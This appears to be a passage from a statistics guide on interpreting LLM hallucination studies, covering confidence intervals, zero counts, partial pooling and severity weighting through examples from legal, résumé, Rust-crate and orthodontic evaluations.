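| Compared with GPT-4 | Absolute reduction | Approximate 95% interval | Relative reduction |
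|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 26 points | 17 to 35 points | 60% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 10 points | 1 to 19 points | 23% |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the rounded rates without accounting for the pairing, so a paired analysis of the individual answers would probably narrow them. The baseline is also open to criticism because the researchers told GPT-4, "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", to make its answers comparable with those of the legal tools. This may have led it to guess more often than a more cautious prompt would have.

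The choice of denominator matters most for a third tool, Ask Practical Law AI. It hallucinated on a little over one question in six, far less often than GPT-4. But 62% of its answers were incomplete, mostly because it draws on a smaller collection of documents, and close to half of the remaining answers were hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues found that its direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

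The tests ran between March and May 2024, so the rates don't describe the current products. The method would still work on them, but entering each question by hand and checking every citation takes a lot of time.

### A model results statement

A fair statement includes the two rates with their counts, the absolute and relative reductions with intervals, and any facts about the test that would change how a reader interprets them. Indukuri and Agrawal could state their main result for GPT-4.1-nano as follows, using only published figures and the calculations above:

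GPT-4.1-nano rewrote 25 synthetic résumés (42 roles) at temperature 0, once with no defence and once with all five layers. The job descriptions were chosen to induce errors, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. The detectors found 62 incidents without the defence (2.48 per résumé) and 3 with it (0.12 per résumé), a fall of 2.36 per résumé (95% interval roughly 0.8 to 3.9), or 95% (roughly 83% to 99%). Three of the 25 defended résumés had a detected incident (12%, interval 4% to 30%). Of the 62 incidents, 55 were foreign cloud terms, and the detector for these shares its code with one of the layers. The other detectors found 7 incidents without the defence and 3 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* ≈ 0.34, treating incidents as independent). Prompt rules alone left no detected incidents, so this test does not show that the other four layers are needed. The study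 did not measure how many roles came back unchanged, whether the rewrites were useful, or how many errors the detectors missed.

They could use the released data to add the share of undefended résumés that had an incident and to replace the rough intervals with paired ones. An abstract has much less room, but one sentence can give the counts and the main caveat: "Detected incidents in 25 résumés fell from 62 to 3, or from 7 to 3 without the error type whose detector shares code with the defence."

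## Reading a range of residual error rates across models and settings

Indukuri and Agrawal report that, with the full defence on, the detected hallucination rate fell to 0.04–0.24 per résumé. This range is only the spread of measured rates across the settings they tested. The uncertainty about the rate in a single setting can be wider, and the range for a forecast about an untested model is much wider still.

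### Spread, uncertainty and prediction

The full defence ran in six cells of 25 résumés each. The intervals below use the Poisson distribution, which describes how a count varies if incidents occur independently at a constant average rate.

| Model and temperature | Incidents | Per résumé | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.00–0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.02–0.35 |
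| GPT-4.1-nano, 0 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.02–0.35 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, 0.3 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.04–0.41 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, 0.7 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.04–0.41 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1.0 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.09–0.52 |

The cells at the two ends of the published range had one incident and six, and their intervals overlap. If both cells had the same true rate, a split at least as uneven as six to one would have a probability of 0.125. This figure overstates the evidence for a difference, because the two cells were chosen as the highest and lowest of six.

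Together the six cells had 21 incidents in 150 rewrites, or 0.14 per résumé. If that were the true rate in every cell, the lowest of six counts would average about 1.4 and the highest about 6.0, close to the observed 1 and 6. Chance alone could therefore produce the whole range, but a real difference between rates of 0.10 and 0.20, for example, would also be hard to detect with 25 résumés per cell.

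The intervals would be roughly 2.4 times as wide if the defended errors clustered in a few résumés as strongly as GPT-4.1-nano's undefended errors did at temperature 0. The published standard deviations show no such clustering in the two end cells, but clustering can't appear in a cell with only one incident. At temperature 0.3, the standard deviation implies that one résumé had two of the four incidents.

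Predicting the rate for an untested model is harder, because the models themselves may differ. Only three models ran at temperature 0, with rates of 0.12, 0.04 and 0.12. A standard prediction interval takes the logarithms of the *k* measured rates and calculates

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

where *s* is their standard deviation and *t* is a multiplier that grows as *k* shrinks. With three models, *t* is 4.3, and the interval for a fourth model runs from below 0.01 to about 1.9 incidents per résumé. The upper end is higher than the undefended rates of GPT-4.1-nano at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. This calculation is crude, but it shows how little three models can establish. Ten models with the same spread would narrow the interval to about 0.02–0.37.

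The published range also mixes the effects of model and temperature. Its low end comes from GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 and its high end from GPT-4.1-nano at 1.0. Only GPT-4.1-nano ran above 0, so a developer who plans to use GPT-4o-mini at 0.7 has no measured rate for that setting.

### What a zero count means

Indukuri and Agrawal calculated the interval in their 0.00 ± 0.00 for the prompt rules alone from the standard deviation of the counts. That standard deviation is zero whenever every count is zero, so the interval would have been ± 0.00 regardless of the number of résumés.

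A better approach is to find the highest true rate that could plausibly have produced no incidents. If the rate is *r* per résumé and incidents are independent, the chance of no incidents in *n* résumés is exp(−*nr*). This falls to 5% when *nr* is about 3, so the upper 95% limit on *r* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 25 résumés the limit is 0.12, which is the rate the full defence had in the same setting. The results, no incidents for one system and three for the other, therefore don't show that either is better. If their true rates were equal, all three incidents would come from the same system a quarter of the time. Indukuri and Agrawal attribute the gap to false alarms in the job-title detector, but chance alone is enough to explain it.

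The zero is still good evidence of a large reduction. Even a rate of 0.12 would be 95% below the undefended 2.48.

The limit of 0.12 depends on incidents being independent. If they come in clusters, the rule applies to affected résumés instead, and up to about 11% of résumés could have errors. If each of those had eight incidents, the true rate could be as high as 0.9 incidents per résumé.

Detecting one hallucination instead of none raises the upper limit on the error rate only from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the two results are much closer than they sound. An experimenter needs about 300 clean outputs to show that fewer than one output in 100 has an error, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than one in 1,000 does. These outputs need to come from different inputs, not repeated draws on the same ones.

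*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a statistics package that reports nothing for samples of fewer than 15 items. The résumé study would meet that minimum, but even 15 items with no errors would still be compatible with an error rate of 0.20.

The rule of three also doesn't apply to the zero cloud counts in cells with the filter on, because the shared function guarantees those zeros. A report can state the prompt-only result as "0 incidents in 25 résumés, upper 95% limit 0.12".

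### Models as a sample

An experimenter who generalises from a few models to others is treating those few as a sample, and "the defence works on models like these" is much harder to support than "the defence worked on these three models". NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the institute's statistical guide for AI tests, makes a similar distinction for questions. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has wider intervals, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

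The résumé study tested three small models, two of them from OpenAI. They were not a random sample of the models that résumé services use, and few experimenters could draw one. But an experimenter can write down a rule for choosing models before testing any. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, picked high-ranking models from two public leaderboards of coding ability. That rule is clear and easy to check, though it selects for strong models rather than widely used ones.

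Zheng and colleagues gave six models 2,794 programming tasks in Rust, a language common in operating systems and browsers. They extracted 48,494 references to crates, Rust's equivalent of packages, from the code, and 22.2% named a crate that wasn't on their list of existing ones. The rates ranged from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus.

They also tested six sizes of one model, Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The rates were all between 18.8% and 21.6%, with no trend by size. That range is less than 3 percentage points, while the rates for six models from different developers covered almost 11. Testing only the Qwen models would greatly understate how much rates vary between models.

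In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) expect this kind of similarity within model families and recommend including it in the analysis. Counting families correctly also matters. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a test of hallucination detectors, describes its four models as four families, but two are different sizes of Qwen2.5.

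Models from different families can also make the same mistakes. In the Rust study, 55% of the distinct module names that models mistook for crates came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented names.

### Pooling and partial pooling

The simplest way to summarise several cells is to pool them into one rate, which is reasonable if the cells use the same inputs, configuration and detectors, and if their rates differ by no more than chance would explain. The result still depends on which cells are included. The pooled rate for the résumé defence is 0.14, but four of the six cells come from GPT-4.1-nano. Averaging the cells within each model, then across the three models, gives 0.11. Using only the three cells at temperature 0 gives 0.09.

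Keeping every cell separate avoids this choice but treats noise as if it were a real difference. A multilevel model is a compromise. It assumes that each cell has its own true rate, that these rates vary around an overall rate, and that each measured rate also contains sampling noise. In a simple version,

estimate for a cell = overall rate + *w* × (the cell's measured rate − overall rate)

*w* = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + sampling variance)

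If the true rates vary a lot compared with the noise, *w* is close to 1 and each cell's estimate stays near its own result. As that variation shrinks, *w* falls towards 0 and the estimates move towards the overall rate. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

For the résumé defence, noise alone should give the six measured rates a variance of about 0.0056 (0.14 divided by 25). Their actual variance is about 0.0043, which noise can fully account for, so the simplest estimate of *w* is 0, giving an estimated rate of 0.14 for every cell. But six small cells aren't enough to show that the true rates are equal. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 0.05, *w* would be about 0.31, and the published 0.04 and 0.24 would become 0.11 and 0.17.

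Luettgau and colleagues use a Bayesian version, which also accounts for uncertainty about how much the true rates vary. They recommend it especially for tests with fewer than 20 data points, and argue that statistical models without partial pooling tend to overestimate differences. With only three language models, the result depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions about how much the models vary. Luettgau and colleagues list the choice of these assumptions as a degree of freedom, so a report should show the results under more than one set.

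The method can be used for more than comparing models. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a related approach to separate random variation between repeated runs from differences between prompts. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on small area estimation, a set of methods for groups with little data of their own, and adds a way to check which estimate is most accurate.

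Larger datasets allow more detailed statistical models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted one to 29,923 results from 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds, the software through which a model plans and uses tools. The statistical model includes a term for how well a particular AI model and scaffold work together on a particular benchmark. A test of a defence needs a similar term for how well the defence works with each AI model, because a defence can help on average and still fail on the model a developer uses.

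### When an average hides the answer

Zheng and colleagues tried two of the defences that Spracklen and colleagues had used, retrieval and self-refinement, on three open models. For retrieval, they added a list of standard-library modules that models often mistake for crates.

| Defence | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | OpenCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.92% | 19.28% | 20.07% |
| Retrieval | 20.00% | 18.32% | 20.41% |
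| Self-refinement | 18.66% | 17.06% | 17.76% |

The paper concludes that retrieval and self-refinement both reduce hallucinations. Self-refinement lowered the rate for all three models. Retrieval lowered the average rate by about 0.8 points but raised the rate slightly for Qwen2.5-Coder, so a developer who uses that model has no reason to add retrieval.

The rise for Qwen2.5-Coder may be noise. If each model produced about 8,000 crate references, an equal share of the total, the standard error of each change would be about 0.6 points. The rise of 0.34 is well within that, and OpenCoder's fall of 0.96 isn't convincing either. Only DeepSeek's fall of 1.92 is clearly larger, and this calculation treats references in the same program as independent. The results from Zheng and colleagues are therefore weak evidence either that retrieval does harm or that it helps in general. The test also favoured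 retrieval, because the list of misused modules came from errors that models had made on the same tasks.

Retrieval did much better in Spracklen and colleagues' Python tests, where it beat self-refinement on both models. In Rust, self-refinement beat retrieval on all three models. The reason is unclear because the languages, models and prompts all differed. Still, anyone who chose a defence for Rust based on the Python results would have chosen the worse one.

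Averaging can also change which method ranks first. Cherif tested six detectors on 600 answers from four small models, with equal numbers of questions on misconceptions, open-domain facts and multiple-choice science. In Self-Evaluation, a model rates its own answer, while Self-Consistency measures how much repeated answers agree. Cherif scored each by AUC.

| Detector | All 600 answers pooled | Average over settings |
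|---|---|---|
| Self-Evaluation | 0.688 | 0.627 |
| Self-Consistency | 0.638 | 0.686 |

The difference between the two averages isn't statistically significant, so neither detector is clearly better. Cherif attributes the reversal to Self-Consistency's score of 0.932 on the multiple-choice questions, which had only five hallucinations in 200 answers. But three of the four models made no errors on those questions and so had no AUC, which leaves only one multiple-choice setting among the nine in the average. Self-Consistency scored 0.778 in that setting, and the published figures imply that Self-Consistency would still lead without it.

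The pooled score is the more misleading one. Models hallucinated in 93% of answers about misconceptions, 74% of open-domain answers and 2.5% of multiple-choice answers. About 87% of the pairs behind the pooled AUC therefore match a hallucinated answer from one question type with a correct answer from another. A rule that used only the question type, flagging everything except multiple-choice answers, would score about 0.87, well above every detector in the study.

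Error rates are easier to combine. If every cell has the same number of outputs, pooling the outputs gives the same error rate as averaging the cells' rates. If the cells differ in size, the pooled rate gives more weight to the larger ones, which may not be the settings that matter most to users.

### How serious the remaining errors are

Two systems with the same residual rate can do very different amounts of harm. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked each of five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one they classed as clinically consequential.

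They sorted errors by what a clinician who believed them might do. Invented treatment protocols, outdated clinical claims and wrong numbers count as clinical errors because they could change a patient's treatment. An invented appliance would waste time and money. An untraceable citation makes the advice harder to check but doesn't change it. Citation errors were by far the most common and largely determined the overall rates.

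| Model | Any hallucination | Clinically consequential | 95% interval for the clinical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% | 5.5–17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% | 6.3–18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% | 9.3–23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% | 7.8–21.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% | 10.1–24.4% |

The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 27 points to 6. After adjusting for multiple comparisons, Allaf and Ozcan found no statistically significant difference in clinical errors between any two models. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are equally safe, since the test had only a 56% chance of detecting a 6-point difference.

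They also write that the two measures rank the models differently, but only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o swap places. In relative terms the gap even widens, because Llama's overall rate is 1.4 times Claude's and its clinical rate 1.6 times. The sevenfold difference between the two kinds of rate is the stronger finding.

The size of that difference depends on how severity is defined. Allaf and Ozcan defined the severity levels themselves after their main analysis and call them exploratory. No outside clinician rated the responses. Under six alternative definitions, the clinical share ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%, so the overall rate was 2.1 to 7.9 times the clinical share. The overall rate is also uncertain. It includes 78 responses that counted as hallucinations only because a request to a citation database failed, and it drops to 74.2% without them.

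The 500 responses also contain less information than 500 independent responses would, because the models tended to make clinical errors on the same questions (the correlation within questions was 0.83). If all five models always failed together, the 500 responses would provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. The interval around the combined rate of 13.0%, which runs from 10.3% to 16.2%, does not account for this correlation. With 100 independent responses, it would be roughly 8% to 21%.

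Allaf and Ozcan don't regard the less serious errors as harmless. A made-up citation prevents a clinician from checking the advice, and even the most careful model included something unsupported in 73% of its responses.

Severity matters in the other studies as well. About 45% of the hallucinated crates in the Rust study were real parts of the standard library that the model had referred to incorrectly. These errors can stop a program from compiling but are less likely than an invented name to lead a programmer to a malicious package. Some recorded names may be errors by the extraction software rather than the model. Five of the ten most common, including "thashset" and "ttcplistener", are real Rust types with an extra "t" in front, possibly because the software misread a tab character.

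The full résumé defence left 21 incidents, of which 10 were anachronisms and 11 were changed titles or companies. Reporting the two counts separately lets readers decide which worries them more, since an interviewer might spot an anachronism and a background check might catch a false job title.

### The worst cell, the average and the deployed cell

A developer with results from several cells can headline the worst one, the average, or the one that matches the product.

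| Figure | Value for the résumé defence | What it is useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst cell | 0.24 | Deciding whether any tested setting is too risky | Rises as the number of cells grows |
| Average | 0.09–0.14, depending on the weights | Estimating errors across a known mix of settings | Can hide a bad setting |
| Deployed cell | 0.12 for GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0 | Estimating errors in one product | Has the least data behind it |

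The worst cell's measured rate is usually a little higher than its true rate, because chance helps determine which cell comes out worst. If all six cells had a true rate of 0.14, the highest measured rate would still average 0.24. With 20 such cells, the highest would average about 0.30 and the lowest about 0.02. A developer who tested more settings would therefore publish a wider range and a worse maximum for the same defence. Running the worst setting again on new résumés removes this bias.

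The best cell has the opposite bias, so it should never be the headline result on its own. A developer who tests several settings and deploys the one with the lowest error rate should test that setting again, because its rate will probably be higher the second time.

For most customers, the most useful cell is the one with the model and temperature the product uses. If those are fixed, an experimenter who can run 150 rewrites would learn more from 150 different résumés in that cell than from 25 in each of six cells. The other cells matter when customers can change the settings or the provider may replace the model. The error rate in the worst cell is then a sensible warning, and the average is useful only if its weights match how often customers use each setting.

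### From a rate to a number of errors

Multiplying the residual rate by the volume of use gives the expected number of errors. Suppose a service rewrites 10,000 résumés a month with GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 1.0. At 0.24 incidents per résumé, it should expect about 2,400 incidents. The interval for that cell, 0.09–0.52, gives a range of 900 to 5,200. If the true rate were exactly 0.24 and incidents were independent, chance would move the monthly total by only about 100 in either direction, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small test.

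By the same calculation, a service that used the prompt rules alone at temperature 0 could have up to about 1,200 incidents a month, even though none of the 25 test résumés had an error.

These totals cover only errors that the four detectors can find. If the detectors caught 60% of all errors and raised no false alarms, 2,400 detected incidents would mean 4,000 real ones. The test also used job descriptions meant to induce errors, so the totals for ordinary job advertisements could be much lower.

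How errors are spread among users also matters. At temperature 0, three of the 25 résumés had an incident under the full defence. If each rewrite independently has a 12% chance of an error, a candidate who tailors her résumé to 20 jobs has a 92% chance of sending at least one flawed version. If the errors instead depend entirely on the résumé, 12% of candidates get a flawed version every time and the rest never do. The monthly total is the same in both cases, but in the second the service could protect the affected candidates by finding the few résumés that cause errors.

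When test inputs differ from ordinary ones, the experimenter can sometimes reweight the results. In the orthodontic test, 45 of the 100 questions contained a made-up element, such as a treatment protocol that doesn't exist. Clinically consequential errors appeared in 26.7% of responses to those questions and 1.8% of responses to the others. At the overall rate of 13.0%, a clinic that asked 1,000 questions would expect 130 such errors. If only 1% of its questions contained a made-up element, the reweighted estimate would be about 20.

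Even 20 may be too low. Under the coding rules, an invented protocol counted only if the question had a made-up element, so the 1.8% omits any protocols that models invented in answer to ordinary questions. The clinic would need someone to read a sample of answers to its own questions.
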